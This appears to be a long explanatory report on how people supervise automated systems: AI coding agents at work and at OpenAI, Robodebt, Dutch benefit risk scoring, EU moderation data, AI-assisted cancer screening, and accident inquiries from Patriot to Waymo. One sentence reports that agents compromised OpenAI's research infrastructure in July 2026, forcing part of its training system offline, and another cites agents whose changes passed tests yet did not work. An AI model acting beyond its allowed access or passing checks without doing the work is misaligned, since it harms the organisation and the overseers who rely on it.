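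### What developers say they do

Users who stop approving commands can still supervise an agent in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, working out the plan with it, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing its output. The first two happen before the agent acts, so a count of approvals and interruptions mostly does not capture them.

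The developers aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. They found code written by agents difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Running tests is much faster than reading thousands of lines and is often a sensible first check. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents whose changes passed the tests and still didn't work. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests.

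Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents regularly. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose regular users because they should understand the technology's limits best. The researchers expect other people to have more trouble. The interviews are good evidence of what kinds of supervision exist, but not of how common each kind is or how many errors it catches.

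Companies that build agents for customers or staff seem to have kept people more involved, at least in 2025. Pan and colleagues, in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use, and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The teams made their agents reliable mostly by keeping them simple and controllable.

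The survey is weak evidence against a decline in supervision, because it describes one moment and the field has changed quickly since. It does show that the longest unsupervised runs in Anthropic's data were not typical of agents at work. An instruction in Claude Code also led to about ten actions on average, although users can let the agent continue for much longer.

### Unaided work at OpenAI

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so their records may show how other workplaces will use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. At the new ratio, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour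 of agent work.

This is one of the few records that show a supervision ratio changing over time, and the change was fast. More of OpenAI's researchers also run four or more agents at once. The practice has spread to ordinary users, and more than 10% of them manage at least three of the company's coding agents at once at some point each week.

In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI published estimates of the share of tasks its agents completed without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

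These figures measure what agents can do, not how well people supervise them. If an agent succeeds without help, its user may have followed every step and found nothing to correct, or may never have looked. The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks include some that succeeded only with human help and some that failed, and the figure doesn't show how many of the failures anyone noticed in time. An agent can also complete its task while doing damage elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down part of the system it used for training.

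Supervisors can have more work even when agents succeed more often. Of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, 77 needed help or failed in March and 54 in October. If researchers now assign twice as many tasks, the number needing attention has risen from 77 to 108.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Watching a training run for signs of trouble is a form of supervision, and it is among the jobs that researchers can now most easily give to an agent.

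## Welfare offices, online platforms and hospitals

When a welfare office, a social network or a hospital automates its decisions, the errors affect people who did not choose the system and often cannot see how it works, whereas a coding agent's failures usually affect the person who assigned the task. Organisations may not notice errors in their automated decisions unless they look for them.

### Robodebt

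In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Officials already compared the income recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer usually looked into the case and might ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt moved this work to software and to the recipients. The software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their past income. If they didn't supply the details, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

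This method, called income averaging, is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging makes it appear that they earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. Under a hypothetical rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight. The person receives a demand for A$5,525 that they do not owe.

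Before Australia's robodebt scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. By Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government abandoned it in 2020.

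In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

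The cost model of supervision helps explain why the checks disappeared. A company that wrongly charges its customers risks losing them, but benefit recipients cannot switch to another provider. Ministers had introduced the scheme to save billions, and each false debt that someone paid counted as money saved. The department therefore had a financial reason not to check, at least until the courts intervened.

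An officer who had to approve each Robodebt notice, but also had to accept income averaging, would have approved most of the same false debts. The officer would have needed time to obtain payslips and authority to reject the average. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but this is only partly right. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also wanted people to have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

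From 2017, members of the external tribunal that hears welfare appeals caught the error and set aside debts based on averaging. The department accepted those rulings but kept using the method for everyone else.

### Officials who kept their place

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used software to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They could not tell whether a high score reflected something suspicious in the claim or merely the applicant's nationality, which was one of the factors the software used. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

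An official who opened a flagged file could still clear it, so the process formally had a human in the loop. But a high score led the official to look for faults, and parents had to prove that their paperwork was complete. As officials then applied the rules, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

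The risk scores caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency for fraud, and the harsh repayment rule applied regardless of how a case began. The case is good evidence that the reviewers lacked the information they needed. It is weaker evidence about how readily they deferred to the software, because it is unclear how often officials overruled a high score when the evidence supported the parents.

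Few public bodies publish counts of how often staff overrule software, and the best-known counts are several years old. Spanish police officers followed the VioGén system's risk assessment in 95% of cases. Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government scrapped it.

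These rates do not show whether staff chose the right cases to leave unchanged. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test this. The county's child-abuse hotline uses a risk score to help staff decide which calls to investigate, and the software miscalculated some scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

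The hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. The Dutch officials also had documents, but they couldn't find out what the score was based on. This difference fits the experiments in which people resisted bad advice better when they had their own grounds for a decision. It also suggests that public bodies could measure how well staff supervise a system by recalculating a sample of old scores and checking whether staff had corrected the errors.

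### Billions of moderation decisions

Online platforms make far more decisions about people than any welfare office. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a post, a product listing or an account to give the user a "statement of reasons" and file a copy in a public database. Each statement records whether software found the content and whether the decision to act on it was fully, partially or not automated.

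In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements filed by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and put the share of fully automated decisions at 43%. That is about 9 million decisions a day with no person involved. Spending 30 seconds checking each one would take about 9,500 reviewers on duty every day. Platforms could in principle employ that many, but most of these decisions are minor, and many concern shop listings that break an advertising rule.

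The available figures do not show whether the automated share has risen. Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed statements from November 2023, soon after the database opened. Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and AliExpress, which together filed 72% of the statements, made most or all of their decisions fully automatically. If "most" means more than half, the overall share was at least 36%, and it may have been well over 70%. The current share of 43% could therefore be somewhat higher or much lower than it was in November 2023.

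The total also depends heavily on which platforms file the most statements. Google Shopping filed 52% of those in the 2023 sample. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, warns that almost any sum across platforms effectively measures Google Shopping. If Google Shopping restricted half as many listings, the overall automated share could fall even if no platform changed how it makes decisions.

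### What counts as automated

Following one platform at a time avoids this problem, but platforms fill in the form differently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements from eight social networks for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated. Meta labelled none of its Facebook and Instagram decisions that way, although its own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, yet recorded almost all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

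These labels have a large effect on the overall share of decisions counted as fully automated. TikTok's fully automated decisions made up about 24% of all statements from the eight networks. If Meta had labelled half of its decisions fully automated, the overall share would have been about 19 percentage points higher.

Some of the disagreement may arise because it is unclear what counts as an automated decision. Suppose a moderator removes a video, and software then deletes 10,000 identical copies. The platform could report 10,000 automated decisions, because nobody looked at the copies, or 10,000 partially automated ones, because a person had judged the content. Both descriptions are defensible, but the share of decisions that appear to involve human supervision would be close to zero under the first and 100% under the second.

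Many decisions never reach the database. YouTube's own report for the same six months lists about 30 million actions the platform took on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the database contains about 170,000. Snapchat reported nearly 20 million but filed about 700,000 in the database. X files statements only about illegal content. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) had found in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* that earlier reporting faults persisted about a year after the database opened. The Commission introduced a common template for the platforms' own reports in July 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues still found substantial inconsistencies at all eight networks.

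TikTok's figures are the clearest evidence of heavy automation, since the company reported it in both 2023 and 2025. They also show that a heavily automated platform can still employ many people. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, compared the platforms' reports from 2023, in which TikTok listed 5,827 human moderators, more than any of the other seven networks. Over four months in 2023 and 2024, TikTok filed 235 million statements, or about 40,000 per moderator. To make all of those decisions themselves, moderators working five days a week would each have had to make nearly one a minute. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that TikTok may leave most decisions to software and reserve its moderators for harder cases.

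Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, since users presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. But some people with a good case never appeal, and the Commission did not compare automated decisions with human ones.

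Appeals also provide little information about harmful content that a platform leaves up. Recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches, is a more useful measure of this. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for automated moderation of user content, but a recall of only 0.15%. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is still 99% accurate. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, but Trujillo and colleagues question whether this is comparable with the figure for user content. Facebook reported a rounded accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%.

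### One radiologist instead of two

Hospitals have produced the strongest evidence that an organisation can reduce human checking without worsening results. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine, according to Lund University.

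The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. In early results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, and screening found 29% more cancers. They made roughly 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so about one scan in eight still had a second reader.

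Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported this result. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

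These rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A gap of 11 women could easily be due to chance, though some news reports presented it as a 12% reduction. The figures are compatible with a true rate from about 35% lower to 19% higher. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a set margin, and it was not. This is good evidence that removing most second readings was safe, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

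The share of cancers that screening found rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Part of this rise could come from slow-growing tumours, since each extra tumour found raises the percentage even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The extra detections therefore did not bring more false alarms.

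The trial tested one system in one country, with radiologists who had trained without it. Hospitals elsewhere would need to check that the software works on their own equipment and patients. The result also does not show what would happen if hospitals removed the remaining reader.

### When the AI is switched off

A trial like MASAI compares two ways of working but does not test how well radiologists would read without AI after years of using it. A colonoscopy study raised concerns about this. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. They still performed some examinations without it, which let researchers see how the doctors did unaided.

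*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI before its introduction with 648 performed without it afterwards. According to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, 19 doctors performed them, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

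Something other than the AI might still have caused the drop. Once AI was introduced, the centres randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it, but this does not make the later patients comparable to the earlier ones. The result held when Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways, and the doctors' workload could have changed. All four centres saw a decline, though The Hospitalist notes that its size varied greatly. A stronger study would have kept some doctors from using AI and followed them over the same months.

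The study covered only about six months, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the software pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. Either change would harm patients. If the whole drop was real, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients for every 1,000 they examined without AI.

Other evidence suggests that using AI does not erode doctors' skills. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes its findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy as a "reassuring signal". AI could plausibly either build skills or weaken them, and the result may depend on whether doctors study what the software highlights or simply wait for it to highlight something.

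### Measuring outcomes

These cases suggest that measuring the results matters more than the number of human checks. MASAI removed nearly half of the reading work, but its researchers had a comparison group and records of later cancers that would have exposed a serious failure. Robodebt removed checks on a much larger scale, without a similar test of whether the debts were real. The Dutch administration kept its reviewers, but the harm continued for years.

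The comparison does not isolate the effect of measurement, because hospitals that run a randomised trial probably also choose better software and train their staff more carefully. Radiologists can also eventually learn whether a woman had cancer, whereas people may never agree on whether a platform was right to remove a joke.

Organisations can also miss the harm if they measure the wrong outcome. A hospital that recorded only its AI-assisted colonoscopies would not have seen that doctors were getting worse at unaided ones. It would discover the problem when the software failed or when a doctor moved to a clinic without it. Hospitals can avoid this by regularly scheduling some examinations without AI, which would also give doctors the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

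A welfare office could find out whether its system was badly wrong by checking a small random sample of debt notices. If one notice in five were false, the chance of finding no false ones in a sample of 50 would be about 1 in 70,000. A few officers with access to payslips could check 50 notices in a couple of weeks. In Robodebt's case, however, the department had the tribunal's rulings from 2017 and kept using averaging for more than two years, so an audit would have helped only if its findings had reached someone willing to stop the scheme.

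## Accident investigations, civil and military

An accident investigation examines a single failure in much more detail than an audit, which can show how often a system goes wrong. Investigators use radar tracks, e-mails and cabin video to work out what a supervisor could see, how much time they had and how they used it.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet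 them.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, and very little information. They sent the aircraft a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment probably had a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

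The board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the missing equipment and the crew's training. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had followed their rules of engagement, which the board considered inadequate.

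Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (The Register, 2004). In between, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and probably stopped every one. However, it found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to a war with so few enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights.

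Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about one in 20,000. But those two were among only eleven targets that Patriots engaged in these incidents and intercepts. A crew that saw a hostile symbol therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the error rate per flight suggests.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

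The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions with each switch. As a result, it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the car to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

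The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, and to record unusual events on a tablet. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

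About 19 minutes earlier, the car had warned the same operator that its automation was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the software first detected the woman, and the operator had reacted as fast, she would have had 2.6 seconds left before impact, and the car needed about 2.1 to stop. But the software had not yet identified a danger, and if it had sounded an alert for every object it had difficulty classifying, operators would probably have learned to ignore the alerts.

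The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. Managers seldom reviewed the cabin video, although their reviews over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

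Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

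### Knight Capital's runaway trading, 2012

The stockbroker Knight Capital used software that sent orders to exchanges much faster than anyone could check them. On 1 August 2012, the software made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, and the company lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the error to a software update. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled. When the update accidentally activated the old code, the server kept sending orders to the market.

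Knight relied on staff to notice unusual positions on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts and did not show account limits. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight's staff had more time than the Patriot crew or the Uber operator. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven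 servers that were working correctly, which spread the problem to those servers.

The SEC concluded that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. It found that a written procedure for double-checking the servers could have prevented the incident. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case. Knight did not admit or deny the findings.

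### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had collected largely accurate sensor data, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis could track aircraft but could not identify their type, so the crew had to do that.

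One crew member picked up a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow a moving aircraft, so the signal may have come from another plane near the airport. Another crew member reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner did not answer radio warnings. The first false report that the airliner was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, which left little time to check it.

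Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation for the defence secretary. He concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably, that the crew's errors had probably not been decisive, and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. Crowe had a stake in the findings because he had initially told the public that the plane was diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the investigation contradicted this.

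Rogers approved the shot, so requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner. A better display might have helped. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain would not have to rely on someone else's report.

### A Waymo car and a school bus, 2026

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to wait. The car stopped and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

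The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report and does not give a probable cause. It also omits how long the agent took and what the agent could see. The car had already stopped, so the agent was under less pressure than the Uber operator. The remedy depends heavily on whether the agent was careless, misunderstood the question or received a poor image, and the public evidence does not settle this.

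There was no collision, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The cars may be safer on average, but in this case the car had correctly stopped before a person gave it incorrect information.

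### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human nearest to an accident had little control over the automated system but received more of the blame than that control justified. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that protects passengers in a crash, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

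The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they had little control in practice because they lacked the information that would have given them a good reason not to shoot. The British inquiry put most of the responsibility on equipment, training and planning rather than on the crew.

The Tempe crash fits better, though not perfectly. The Uber operator could have prevented it by watching the road, and she chose to stream a television show. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. The NTSB spread responsibility among her, the company, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona, but prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

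The Knight Capital case does not fit this pattern, because the SEC held the company responsible and did not name the technician who missed the server. But the rule the SEC enforced applied to brokerage firms, so the order shows little about whom Knight's managers blamed.

The crew of the Vincennes made errors despite having accurate data, so blaming them was at least partly justified. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew were blamed in the leaked findings. But this could still obscure the part played by the displays and by the equipment that an operator had to adjust by hand. The Navy disciplined nobody, and the defence secretary withdrew the one administrative censure that a commander had issued.

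Two days after the NTSB's preliminary report on the Waymo case, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined a cause. The agent had real control over the decision, since a "Yes" should have kept the car waiting. But Waymo also chose to let a single answer send the car past a bus whose stop arms were out.

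Elish's idea therefore describes some press coverage and the Tempe prosecution better than the official inquiries, partly because the inquiries have a different purpose. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future accidents, so it has good reason to examine the company as well as the operator. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is often easier when the defendant was at the wheel.

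### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed that December, it had put a second employee back in each car, limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber turned the factory-fitted automatic braking back on and reprogrammed its own software to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

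The crash led Uber to restore human checks, as the theory of supervision by incident would predict, but Uber also improved the software. In the company's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman without human help. Uber sold its self-driving division in January 2021, so there was little time to see whether its two-person rule would last. Other companies have since removed safety drivers from their commercial services.

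Knight Capital's settlement required an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and enforced limits automatically. An automatic limit works without anyone watching a screen, so this remedy shifted supervision from people monitoring trades during the day to people setting limits beforehand. Knight merged with a rival within a year of the incident, so it is hard to trace whether its reforms lasted, but the rule it broke still applies to other brokers.

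The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operated in a way that gave crews more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to involve heavier attacks by aircraft and missiles at the same time. Such attacks would make it harder to give crews more control, because a crew facing many attackers has less time for each one, and the Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. The British board's recommendations included research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, added a check of each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

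After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the Aegis displays and introduce psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Both measures were meant to help people make better decisions in the time they had, without giving them more decisions to approve.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, before the January incident, to update the software that handled school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the update. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*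 (2026) notes that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and penalised.

### Accidents that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often supervision works. Suppose Patriot crews face 100 mistaken classifications and correctly hold fire in 98 of them. An inquiry into the two shootdowns would find two failures in two cases, while the 98 successes might be recorded only in a log. The Register quotes one account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who burst in on a crew, shouting "Don't shoot!" If this did prevent a mistake, it is known from an anecdote rather than from a systematic record of successful interventions.

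After an operator took over one of Uber's test cars, the car's tablet prompted them to record whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Counting these answers and reviewing the videos could have provided better evidence of how often operators prevented a crash and how often they intervened needlessly. The NTSB's report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the test cars, but does not give the number of crashes that operators prevented.

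Failures can go unnoticed if they cause no damage. Austin's school district had reported about two dozen incidents with Waymo cars by January 2026, and the bus in the NTSB's case carried cameras that filmed passing vehicles. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Koopman asks whether the cars had been passing buses all along without Waymo noticing or correcting it. A city without cameras on its buses would report fewer incidents even if the cars behaved the same way.

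Military inquiries are also limited because the armed forces often investigate themselves and withhold part of what they find. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its 2005 summary does not describe what each Patriot crew saw and did. The published Vincennes report has names and other passages removed. Outsiders cannot examine the Patriot crew's final minute in the same detail as the Uber operator's gaze, which they can follow almost second by second. The military cases may seem to involve fewer individual mistakes partly because the public record contains less about individuals.

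## Weapons in service: which functions were automated and when

Inventories of weapons can help establish how many weapons can fire without a person approving each shot, and how long such weapons have existed. Accident inquiries explain how particular crews failed, but they don't answer either question. Researchers compile inventories mostly from brochures, manuals and press reports, so the inventories are better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how soldiers use it.

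An attack has roughly six steps: find an object, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, fire, and assess the result. Engineers can automate each step separately and have automated different ones in different weapons.

| Weapon | In use since | Find, identify, select | Approve | Fire and guide | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-range guns on ships, such as Phalanx | About 1980 | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stop it | Machine | Machine |
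| Long-range air defence, such as Patriot | 1980s | Machine, with checks by the crew | Crew or machine, depending on the mode | Machine | Machine and crew |
| Vehicle protection systems | 1978 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Crew, afterwards |
| Harpy, an anti-radar drone | Early 1990s | Machine, within a preset area | A person, for the whole mission | Machine | People, afterwards |
| Attack drones with automatic final guidance | 2010s | Operator, often with software's help | Operator | Machine in the final dive | People, afterwards |

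By about 1980, machines could carry out every step from finding a target to firing at it, at least against incoming missiles. Since then, the main changes have been in how many countries own such weapons and what the weapons can attack.

### From gunsights to automatic guns

In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, but the gunner still had to track it by hand. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how faster aircraft and missiles left crews less time to do this. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles that flew low over the water. The US Navy later adopted Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down such missiles by itself. By 2017, its makers had produced over 850 for more than 20 countries.

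Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in 50 seconds, and at 900 metres a second it arrives in 17. A crew that needs 20 seconds to judge the threat can approve each shot against the slower missile but not against the faster one.

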